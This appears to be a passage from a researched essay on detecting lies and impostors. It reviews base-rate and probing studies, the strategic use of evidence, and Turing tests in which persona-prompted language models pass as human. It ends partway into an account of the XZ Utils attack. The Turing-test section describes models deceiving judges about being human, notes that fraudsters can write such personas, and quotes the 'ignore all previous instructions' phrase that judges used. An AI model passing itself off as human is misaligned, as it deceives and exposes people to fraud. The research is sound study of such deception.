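accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

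On Bond and DePaulo's averages, judges correctly identify 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If 80% of messages are honest, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 61 + 0.2 × 47, or about 58%. If only 20% are honest, it is about 50%. The difference comes only from the mix of messages, since the judges' ability is the same in both cases.

In *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) tested whether this holds in conversation. They varied the share of honest messages in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line with that share in all three, with an average correlation of .61, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The pattern appeared both in people who took part in the conversation and in those who only watched, and in both friends and strangers. Levine and colleagues call the model logically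 incompatible with interpersonal deception theory, which treats interactivity as a major influence on accuracy.

The result is solid, but it doesn't show whether people talking with a sender lean further towards belief than onlookers do. A person who believed every statement would be right exactly as often as people told the truth, so any group that leans strongly towards belief will produce a high correlation between accuracy and the share of true statements, almost by arithmetic. Finding that correlation in conversation shows that people talking with a sender still lean towards belief. If they leaned further than onlookers, both groups' accuracy would still rise in a straight line as the share of true statements rose, but more steeply for the people in the conversation.

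### The 2015 exchange

One of the six objections in Burgoon's (2015) *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* is that the model describes a pattern without explaining it. This seems right of the formula, which takes people's accuracy on truths and lies as given. Truth-default theory has to supply the explanation, and Burgoon argues that interpersonal deception theory can explain the same results.

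Burgoon also argues that Levine and colleagues misrepresented the theory and the evidence for it, misunderstood what counts as interactive deception, and so set up an invalid test. If the advantage of conversation comes from feedback and repair, a test needs exchanges long enough for the liar to notice a doubt and respond to it. A short question and answer is two-way, but it gives the liar little chance to do either.

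As a last objection, Burgoon points to data in which people's judgments tracked how deceptive the messages were, which would mean that listeners do notice something. Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, reply that people are insensitive to whether others are telling the truth, including in conversation. They reanalyse Burgoon's conversational data and conclude that their model fits the data better.

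The pooled evidence on sensitivity lies between the two positions but closer to Park and Levine's. If people were completely insensitive, they would accept lies as often as truths, but in Bond and DePaulo's figures they accept 53% of lies and 61% of truths. That eight-point gap is real but too small to help much in deciding whether to trust a correspondent.

### Other tests

*Deception and Communication Media* (Brundell, 2011), a doctoral thesis from outside this dispute, found a general truth bias but no evidence that interaction between sender and receiver changed either the bias or accuracy. One thesis cannot outweigh the pooled comparisons, but it is a reason to think that any effect on belief is modest.

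In most of these experiments the researchers told people when to lie, and nobody lost anything by being fooled. The economists Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, used a game in which lying paid. The 310 participants played as buyers and sellers. Each seller drew a card from five red and five black ones and recommended a colour to the buyer, who could not see the card. The buyer earned €20 by choosing the card's true colour, while the seller earned €20 whenever the buyer chose red. A seller with a black card therefore had a reason to lie, and the buyer knew it. (In some sessions, the seller recommended holiday packages labelled red or black instead.)

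In half of the rounds, the seller had 10 seconds to make a recommendation face to face. In the other half, the buyer also had 90 seconds to ask anything. Buyers were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a seller's advice to choose red when the advice was good than when it was bad, so they had some ability to detect lies. The extra conversation did little to improve that ability, which counts against the common-sense view that talking to someone exposes their lies. The result also gives little support to interpersonal deception theory, which predicts that conversation makes detection worse. Because the rounds with questions were much longer, the experiment cannot separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of spending more time with the seller.

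These studies used face-to-face or recorded speech, but sustained correspondence is usually written. Eskritt, Fraser and Bosacki had pairs discuss a social issue either in the same room or by instant messaging, and secretly asked some people to misrepresent their opinions. They did not warn the partners that deception might be involved, which makes the situation more like an ordinary chat. Truth bias and accuracy were about the same in both settings. Both were two-way conversations, so the experiment does not test whether replying helps a liar, but it gives some reason to expect people to be about as trusting in a text chat as in person.

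### More belief with the same accuracy

The evidence on belief is therefore better than the evidence on accuracy. The base-rate model shows how conversation could make people more believing without making them worse at telling lies from truths. Suppose that conversation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to believe any statement, true or false. Someone who accepts 61% of truths and 53% of lies as an onlooker would accept 71% and 63% as a partner in the conversation. The table gives the share of judgments that the onlooker and the partner would each get right.

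| Share of messages that are honest | Onlooker | Partner in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% |
| 10% | 48% | 40% |

When truths and lies are equally common, as in most deception experiments, the partner's extra trust doesn't change overall accuracy, because the partner accepts one more truth for each additional lie. The same trust makes the partner right more often among honest people but less often among liars. If 90 out of 100 messages are lies, the onlooker believes about 48 of the lies and the partner about 57.

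A 10-point increase is near the upper end of what the studies support, and the conversations in them lasted minutes. Over two months of daily conversation with a liar, the increase could grow as rapport builds, or it could disappear, as the strangers' extra rapport did in the 2001 experiment.

Knowing that most messages are lies seems to help people only briefly, though in principle they could use it to demand more before believing anything. For *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* (2014), researchers told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to watch would be truthful, then had them indicate throughout each statement whether they thought the speaker was lying. What they were told affected their early judgments, but all three groups became more inclined to believe the speaker as each statement went on. By the end, even the group told that only 20% would be truthful was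 no more likely to answer "lie" than "truth". The participants only watched the speakers and did not talk with them.

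## Does asking questions protect the person who asks?

In experiments, ordinary follow-up questions did not help people detect lies, and they made the person answering seem more honest. Questions helped when they were easier for honest people to answer than for liars, or when the questioner had facts to check the answers against.

### The probing effect

*Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (Levine and McCornack, 2001) calls this result the probing effect. A probe is a follow-up question that asks a speaker to say more or challenges what they said.

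*The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989) analysed 148 short interviews between students who were strangers. The interviewer went through a personality questionnaire that the interviewee had filled in, and the interviewee either answered honestly or lied about every item. For the first minute, interviewers asked only whether each answer was "true" or "false". Half of them then began asking why, and kept asking until they understood the reason. None of the interviewers knew that anyone might be lying.

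Interviewers who asked follow-up questions gave an average honesty rating of 11.25, compared with 10.19 for those who did not. Levine and McCornack put the size of this effect at r = .22, a modest correlation. The interviewers who asked follow-up questions were no better at telling liars from truth tellers.

One weakness of the comparison is that explaining an answer takes much longer than saying "true". In the half-minute after the follow-up questions began, the students who had to explain themselves talked for about seven to nine seconds in every fifteen, and the others for about one. The interviewers may have liked some students more because they had heard more from them. The difference also disappeared when the researchers told the interviewers that some students might have lied and asked them for a verdict of truth or lie.

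Buller, Strzyzewski and Comstock (1991), in the first part of *Interpersonal deception*, included friends as well as strangers and made half of the interviewers suspicious beforehand. The probing effect was much larger this time (r = .57), and neither questions, suspicion nor friendship improved detection. The suspicious interviewers' questions sounded less suspicious than other people's, apparently to hide their doubts. Someone who begins to doubt a friendly correspondent might well ask only gentle questions too, and those are the easiest to answer.

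### Three explanations

Levine and McCornack tested three explanations of the effect:

- **Behavioural adaptation:** people who face questions notice the doubt and make an effort to seem honest, and the effort works.
- **Confidence:** questioning makes people surer that they can spot a lie, so they trust their first impression, which is usually to believe.
- **A probing heuristic:** people follow a rule of thumb that someone who has faced questions has passed a check, whatever the answers were like.

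Most researchers favoured behavioural adaptation, which fits interpersonal deception theory's view that liars adjust to a listener's doubts. But people's behaviour under questioning did not fit this explanation well. In the 1989 interviews, for example, they paused more and made more speech errors, which most people take as signs of lying. Levine and McCornack counted nine changes in behaviour across the earlier studies, six of which should have made the speaker look less honest.

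For Study 1, they filmed 17 students explaining their answers to an attitude questionnaire. The researchers had altered two of each student's four answers, and the student had to defend the altered answers as if they were genuine. After each explanation, an interviewer outside the camera's view asked the student to say a little more. Levine and McCornack then chose eight clips, four of them truthful and four deceptive, and made four versions of the tape:

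- The neutral version kept the interviewer's original request.
- In the friendly version, the interviewer first said that the answer sounded reasonable.
- In the suspicious version, the interviewer first expressed doubt that the student had really chosen that answer.
- The last version had no question. The researchers cut it out and joined the two halves of the student's answer together.

The interviewer never appeared on screen, so the researchers could replace the question by changing only the soundtrack. They asked 134 other students how natural the tapes seemed. All four versions scored well, although the suspicious one scored slightly lower.

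Each of the 337 participants then watched one of the four versions, which all showed the same eight students giving the same answers with the same gestures and pauses. Viewers who heard a question rated the students as more honest than viewers who did not. A change in the students' behavior cannot explain this difference. The students had just been asked a question even in the version that left it out, so any extra effort to seem honest was present in all four.

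The effect can therefore occur without any change in the speaker's behaviour, though such changes may add to it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Come to Think of It*, Stiff and Miller (1986) filmed people answering friendly or suspicious questions, then dubbed neutral questions over both, so viewers heard the same questions but saw different behaviour. Viewers judged the people who had faced suspicion slightly more truthful (r = .14), whether or not they were lying. This difference most likely came from the speakers' behaviour.

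Another possible reading of Study 1 is that a long explanation can sound defensive when nobody has asked for it, so removing the question makes the same words less convincing. On this reading, the question makes the explanation seem normal but doesn't suggest that anyone has checked it.

If the confidence explanation were right, viewers would feel surer of their judgments about students who had faced questions, and surer viewers would be more likely to believe the students. The results did not support this explanation. But these viewers had not asked the questions themselves, so people may still gain false confidence from their own questioning.

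Studies 2 and 3, with 136 and 143 participants, tested the probing heuristic. The results of Study 2 were ambiguous, so the paper's only clear direct support comes from Study 3, whose results were consistent with the heuristic. Study 1 supports it indirectly, because the rival explanations failed there.

A study in New Mexico prisons adds some support. Gary Bond, Malloy and colleagues expected inmates to tend to assume that people lie, and to become even more suspicious after asking questions. The judges secretly signalled a first verdict with a thumb up or down, then asked questions and judged again. When the inmates relied on mental shortcuts, they too shifted towards belief.

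If people do follow such a rule, it probably works well when a customs officer or an auditor has asked the questions and checked the answers. It works badly in a private chat, where the only person who could check the answers is the one asking. After ten fluent replies, that person may feel that the correspondent has been tested, even though nobody has checked the answers.

### Questions that liars find harder

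Levine's later work shows that some questions do help. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes experiments in which participants played a difficult trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the experimenter left the room partway through, the answers were within easy reach, and the partner suggested cheating. The researchers later interviewed the participants on video about whether anyone had cheated, and other people watched the videos and judged who was honest.

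Viewers were right 50% of the time or less when the interviewer followed up a denial with "Why should I believe you?", but 70% of the time when the interviewer asked what the partner was going to say. Honest participants knew what their partner would say, but cheats had to guess whether the partner would confess. "Why should I believe you?" surprised honest people and made them look guilty, since they had little to offer except another denial.

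*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six studies that repeated this kind of comparison. The best questions reliably produced accuracy above 70%, and in the final study the choice of questions moved accuracy from 32%, which is worse than chance, to 73%. Experience did not protect viewers from bad questions, which misled federal investigators but not students in two of the studies. *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023) reports a similar range, from about 30% to 65%, among 81 South Korean students who watched interviews in English.

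A harsher tone does not seem to have the same effect. Levine, Shulman and colleagues compared accusatory, non-accusatory and bait questions with questions that relied on false evidence. Viewers were 72% accurate overall, and their accuracy differed little between the four styles. It fell to 62% once the researchers left out confessions and adjusted for the mix of honest and dishonest participants. The style had more effect on confessions. 80% of cheats confessed when they faced false evidence, compared with 20% when they faced non-accusatory questions.

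Confessions also explain much of the most impressive result in this field. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a study in which expert interviewers could ask whatever they liked about cheating in the trivia game. Each interviewer was right at least 94.7% of the time, and students who later watched the videos were right 93.6% of the time. But cheating had occurred in 40 of the 89 games, and the interviewers obtained confessions in 34 of those, with no false ones. Someone who judged only those who confessed to be cheaters would have been right in 83 of the 89 cases, or 93%. The experts were good at getting people to confess, which is useful in police work but less useful against a swindler on a messaging app, who can stop replying.

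### Holding back what one knows

Questions can also protect the person who asks them if that person finds out some of the answers first. Investigators call this the strategic use of evidence. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a shopping mall robbery in which cameras recorded a suspect in the building. The interviewer asks about the suspect's movements that day without mentioning the footage. An innocent person will usually mention the mall, while a guilty one tends to leave it out. A guilty suspect who senses that there is evidence may then admit to visiting the mall but not the shop, contradicting their earlier account.

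The interviewer can also reveal the evidence in stages. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection*, the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited the central station, and later discloses that a camera recorded the suspect collecting a package there at a particular time. This gives a liar several chances to commit to a false story before learning what the interviewer knows.

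In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) reviewed the main methods of detecting lies from what people say and judged this one the most promising. In the pooled results they cite, disclosing evidence late and gradually increased guilty participants' contradictions of it by 1.72 standard deviations, a large effect. Innocent people also contradict the evidence because they forget or misremember, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further, not proof of guilt.

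Accuracy varied between experiments. In one with 82 police trainees, those who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. In another, five officers used several techniques on mock suspects. Strategic interviews gave 54% accuracy on liars and 42% on truth tellers, no better overall than disclosing the evidence at the start. A new procedure the researchers were testing did better, with 67% on liars and 74% on truth tellers.

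The technique depends on having reliable facts from a source other than the person answering. Buller and colleagues suspected in 1989 that their interviewers had failed because strangers knew too little about each other to recognise a false answer. Knowing the topic also seems to help. In a study described by Social Science Space, students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews dealt with matters familiar to them.

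Most people who chat with a stranger have no camera footage, but they can sometimes look up a useful fact before asking a question. The investment website in the Ohio fraud complaint was one day old. If the Californian in that complaint had looked up its age before paying, he could have asked the correspondent how long the platform had been operating. Had the answer been "five years," he would have known it was a lie, however friendly the tone.

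### Answers that satisfy and answers that can be checked

Suppose a stranger online says they are a nurse at a particular hospital in Seattle. A wary reader might ask what they like about the job, but anyone who writes fluently can answer that, whether or not they are a nurse. Asking whether the stranger is a real person has the same weakness, since an impostor can say yes.

The reader could instead ask which ward the stranger will be working on tomorrow, then find the hospital's number independently, ring it and ask for them. An impostor can't make the answer to this question true by writing well.

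The answer must also be hard for an impostor to get right. The hospital's address is a poor test because the impostor can look it up too. The table uses illustrative pass rates to show how useful each question is if only 10% of such strangers are genuine.

| Question | Genuine strangers who pass | Impostors who pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability genuine after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you like about your job? | 95% | 95% | 1 | 10% |
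| What is the hospital's address? | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | About 10.5% |
| Which ward will you be on when I ring? | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |

For comparison, a question that let the reader correctly judge 70% of genuine strangers and 70% of impostors would have a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. A "genuine" verdict would raise the probability that a stranger is genuine from 10% to only 21%, which is useful but a poor basis for sending someone money.

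Some genuine nurses will fail the telephone test because they are busy, or because the hospital won't connect an unknown caller. Even so, if the stranger fails the test, the probability that they are genuine falls to about 2%, based on the table's figures.

How checkable a statement is can also help people judge whether it is true, even before they check it. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, collected true and false accounts of how students had spent the previous 15 minutes on campus. Some participants rated how truthful each account was. Others rated only how verifiable it was, for example because it mentioned a card payment, a security camera or an identifiable witness. In an experiment with 230 participants, the truthfulness ratings barely separated true accounts from false ones (0.10 standard deviations), while the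 verifiability ratings separated them clearly (1.23). A smaller experiment had found no clear advantage for judging verifiability.

This shortcut works only if liars avoid details that someone could check, and a swindler who expects nobody to call the hospital can name a ward as easily as a nurse can. Brennen and Magnussen note that true accounts contain more checkable details on average, but they consider the method unready for police work, partly because its inventors took part in many of the studies with the largest effects.

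Even a successful call shows only that the stranger works where they say they do. If the nurse then recommends an investment platform, the reader needs to check the platform separately, for example by looking for it in a financial regulator's own register. The check must also be hard for a fraudster to pass. The Michigan man in the Ohio complaint tested his platform by asking for a small withdrawal, but the swindlers could afford to pay it because they expected him to send more.

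## What makes a text correspondent seem human and attentive, and is the impression reliable?

Most people judge someone they met in a chat by how the replies feel, and few would make an outside check such as ringing a hospital. A correspondent seems attentive if the replies come promptly, build on earlier messages and show understanding. Language models can now write replies like this, and with suitable instructions they can also pass as human. In recent tests, judges who knew that one of their two correspondents was a program identified the real person no more often than chance.

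### Speed

In spoken conversation, people leave about a quarter of a second between turns. They can reply this quickly only because they predict what their partner will say and plan an answer in advance, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. The psychologist Emma Templeton and colleagues found that people felt more connected to partners who responded faster. To test whether speed alone creates this impression, they played listeners clips of conversations that were identical except for the response times (Dartmouth, *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other*, 2022). Listeners thought the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter.

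According to the summary in MindBlog's *How fast people respond to each other* (2022), the researchers call responses within 250 milliseconds an "honest signal" because they are too quick for conscious control. Templeton told PsyPost (2022) that people can respond this quickly only if they understand their partner and anticipate where the partner is going. A fast spoken response is therefore hard to fake, which makes it close to what Donath calls an assessment signal.

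A text message gives no such evidence. Even a close friend needs several seconds to type a sentence, and can think about it first. A program can produce the sentence almost at once, and whoever runs it can add a delay to make it look typed. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* notes that customers expect a chatbot to answer quickly, but that a moderate delay may make a virtual companion seem more human.

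### Relevance to earlier messages

In the 1980s, the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli defined interactivity by how the messages in an exchange relate to one another. An exchange is two-way if messages only go in both directions, and reactive if each message responds to the one before it. It is fully interactive when a message also takes account of how the earlier messages relate to one another.

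Suppose someone writes on Monday that a job interview went badly, and on Thursday that the company has phoned. The reply "What did they say?" is reactive. "And you were so sure you'd ruined it! What did they say?" is interactive, because it connects Thursday's message with Monday's.

Software could create some of this impression before language models could hold a conversation. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues tested several versions of a film search website. Visitors felt more strongly that the site was responding to them when it displayed a history of what they had done there. A chat function did little to strengthen that feeling.

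A language model can refer back to old messages without any effort to remember them. For each reply, the software gives the model its instructions and the conversation so far, and the model generates text that fits both. If the whole conversation fits in the model's input, the model can use a remark from three weeks ago as easily as the latest one. A friend's question about an interview you mentioned three weeks ago suggests that it stayed on the friend's mind, but the same question from a program shows only that the interview is in the transcript.

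### Signs of being understood

The psychologist Harry Reis studies perceived partner responsiveness, the belief that another person understands, values and cares about you. Some conversational habits seem to accompany this belief. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people who asked more follow-up questions had partners who responded faster, and people who made more validating remarks responded faster themselves. These are correlations, so a conversation that was already going well may have prompted the questions and validating remarks.

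Responsiveness in this sense is an impression, and impressions formed through text can easily be wrong. Joseph Walther's hyperpersonal model, from the 1990s, explains how people who only write to each other can come to feel closer than they would in person. The writer chooses what to mention and can revise a message until it gives the right impression. The reader can't see or hear the writer and fills the gaps from the few details available, often generously. Someone who mentions feeding a neighbour's cat may seem kind and dependable, since nothing in the messages contradicts it. The reader then writes more warmly, and the writer responds warmly too and begins to act more like the person the reader imagines.

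Walther did not claim that text always works this way, and many written exchanges stay cool or businesslike. His model was also about people writing to people. But the reader supplies much of the closeness it describes, and could do so no matter who or what wrote the messages.

Readers differ in how human they find the same kind of exchange. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians chat with an AI assistant once a week for four weeks and rate how much each chat resembled a conversation with a human. All the measured features of the participants and conversations, such as age, topic and model, together explained 21% of the variation in the ratings. Adding each participant's general tendency to rate high or low raised the figure to 64%. Older participants and those who already trusted language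 models tended to find the assistant more human.

### Feeling heard by a program

A program can make people feel heard, though less so when they know it is a program. In a 2024 experiment, Yin and colleagues gave people replies from an AI or another person and varied the label saying which had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, these effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the AI and the human, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

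*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one "human" or "AI". Participants found the replies labelled "human" more empathetic, but were less impressed if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. Readers evidently respond to the thought that somebody took the trouble to write a reply, as well as to its wording. This may be why people in the newer study tended to choose human empathy even though they rated the AI's replies higher.

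The effect of a label can be fairly small. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 participants rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic when they thought a human had written it. With a difference of that size, a random reader who saw the "human" label would give a higher rating than one who saw the "AI" label roughly 58% of the time. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no higher than advice labelled as AI alone.

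The human label also made the advice seem more reliable, by 0.28 standard deviations, though no easier to understand. Readers were using what they were told about the author to judge whether the advice was correct. That may be sensible if they have good reason to think doctors are more accurate than programs, but it also means that a program passing as a person gains some credibility as well as some warmth.

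### Can judges tell a person from a program?

Labels matter less if readers can recognise a program without one. Researchers usually check whether they can with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the three-party version, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which is the person.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games among undergraduates and paid online participants. The judge saw both chats side by side in an interface that looked like an ordinary messaging app. Each game lasted up to five minutes and typically contained eight messages. The program's messages arrived after a short delay based on their length and that of the previous message.

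The programs were three language models and, for comparison, ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. Some of the models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 more games, each 15 minutes long, with about 22 messages in each conversation. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

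| Program | Length of game | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
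| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A judge who guessed at random would choose the program half the time. ELIZA's low scores show that judges were paying attention and could recognise a weak imitation. But when judges faced GPT-4.5 with its persona, they chose the real person in only 27% of games. The likelihood ratio of being chosen as the human was therefore 27 ÷ 73, or about 0.37, so being chosen was evidence of being a program.

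This odd result makes sense if judges were comparing both correspondents with their own idea of how people write, and the persona fitted that idea better than most real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Expectations about AI also mattered. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

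The models did much worse without the persona, but this is little protection against fraud, because a swindler can write a persona too.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, for example by asking about the other party's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the other party was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

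Most of these questions are as easy to pass as "What do you like about your job?" would be for someone pretending to be a nurse. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of text about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Judges were most accurate in games where they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, which can make a language model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they chose a correspondent as the human because it didn't know something an AI would be expected to know.

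### Do longer conversations help?

People could tell earlier programs from humans somewhat better than chance, even in very short chats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players correctly identified which it was 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when talking to a bot.

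In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, even though a longer conversation gives a program more chances to slip. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) similarly found no significant effect of length when people read group discussions and tried to identify the human one. With discussions of 16 posts, readers' accuracy was close to chance, perhaps because they lost concentration.

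Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran games of 30 to 100 minutes in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to struggle, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language.

These games were long, but judges typically asked only about five questions, and each judge also had to answer someone else's questions. There were so few games that the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The games were also much shorter than two months of daily messages. The experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closer, with seven days of messaging.

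### The rules people use

When Jones and Bergen asked judges to explain their verdicts, the most common reasons were about style, such as a typo or a human-sounding turn of phrase. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied such cues in six experiments with 4,600 participants. People read profiles like those in job applications, on dating sites and on Airbnb, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time.

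The readers agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing at random. They shared several rules of thumb, most of which were wrong.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to suggest | What it actually suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Family topics or first-person words | A human author | Neither |
| Grammatical mistakes | An AI | A human author |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | An AI | A human author |
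| Repetition or nonsense | An AI | An AI |

Mistakes that readers share are easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict readers' verdicts and used it to select the AI profiles most likely to seem human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

The AI profiles came from models older than ChatGPT, but people make similar mistakes with newer ones. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on style were wrong more often than right. Many treated colloquial language as a sign of a person, and one explained a choice by pointing to a missing comma and a casual word like "gonna". Judges did somewhat better when they considered whether an answer revealed a personal history, tastes or feelings, but these judges were less confident in their final verdicts. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026)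 reports that signs of humanity such as emotion also misled readers of online advice about diabetes.

These failures could mean that AI text no longer contains clues, or that readers overlook the clues it does contain. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguished between these possibilities in experiments with more than 3,800 people. Each participant saw two short answers to a question about a story, one from a person and one from a GPT model, and had to identify either the human answer or the AI answer. The researchers also built a statistical model that did the same task using features such as length, typos and punctuation.

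The statistical model was right 98.3% of the time with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5, so the clues were still there, but people made much less use of them. On a scale where zero means guessing, their ability to pick out the AI answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, and their ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27.

Longer answers were the main clue to GPT-4, while punctuation and the absence of typos were better clues to GPT-5. A reader who had learned to distrust long answers would therefore have needed a new rule for GPT-5. In a private chat, an impostor could also tell the program to leave out some punctuation and add a few typos.

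### Does practice help?

Practice with immediate feedback helps people tell AI texts from human ones in some settings. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers attempted this task. Those who found out immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging their own ability. Those who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Jakesch and colleagues had also tried immediate feedback and payment for correct answers, but neither raised accuracy much above chance.

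Experience with AI has mixed effects too. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users were good at recognising AI-written articles without training, while people who rarely or never used language models were poor at it and overconfident. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the AI answer, but no better at picking out the human one. In Jones and Bergen's chats, frequent use made no consistent difference. The amount of text may partly explain these differences, since an article gives an experienced reader many sentences to examine, while messages in those chats were limited to 300 characters.

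Seeing more human and AI text mixed together online does not seem to make people better at telling them apart, and may make AI text seem more human, according to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which cites work by Chein and colleagues. Outside a laboratory, people rarely get the immediate feedback that helped the Czech participants, and they cannot learn from mistaking a program for a person if they never find out.

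### Imitating someone the reader knows

Most of these judges were dealing with strangers, and a friend of the supposed writer might notice more. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program designed to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. The judges were 20 of the author's friends and colleagues, who had up to ten minutes to discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

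Judges picked the real author over the program in 13 of 20 rounds, and picked the program over a friend who was also imitating the author in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, and with so few rounds only a very large difference would have been detectable.

The rules made the judges' task harder by discouraging questions about shared memories, such as a past birthday gift. These questions are probably the hardest for an impostor who doesn't have access to those memories. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite research in which people ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. Current imitation methods failed with people who knew that person but worked far better with strangers.

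### When nobody suspects a program

The judges in these tests knew that a program might be writing and were trying to detect it, a task that someone reading an ordinary email doesn't have. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, examined what happens when nobody mentions AI.

In one study, researchers asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Each group saw a different kind of email: a thank-you note from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a job applicant's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants received different information about the emails. They then rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity, trustworthiness and diligence. The table shows the average combined ratings, where zero is the overall average.

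| What participants heard about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the whole message | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as people who were assured that Alex wrote every word. Mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the ratings, but only a fifth as much as knowing that AI wrote the email. If people weighted their impressions by how likely each origin seemed, they put the chance that AI had written the email at about 19%.

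They had reason to put it higher, since 46% of them had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

The emails were imaginary, and each participant read only one. The researchers collected the answers in late 2024, so people may be more suspicious now. The experiment also assumed that Alex existed, so it shows only that readers overlook the possibility that a real sender used AI, which is a smaller mistake than overlooking the possibility that the sender does not exist. Even so, it suggests that the Turing tests overestimate how often people would detect a program in everyday correspondence, just as lie detection experiments probably make people look more alert than they are. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones says people should be "much less confident" that a stranger they meet online is human.

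Zhu and Molnar's participants were less suspicious of people close to them than of Americans in general. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

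## What happens when months of attentive messages become cheap?

Long before programs could hold a conversation, a patient person could earn trust by being helpful for months or years. An attacker used this approach to compromise the software project XZ Utils.

### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system use it. It is open source, which means anyone can read the code and propose changes. The programmer Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby and decided which changes to accept.

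Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records. In October 2021, an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" sent the project a small improvement, then kept sending more. Even in hindsight, these early contributions seem harmless. By May 2022, Collin was telling others that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

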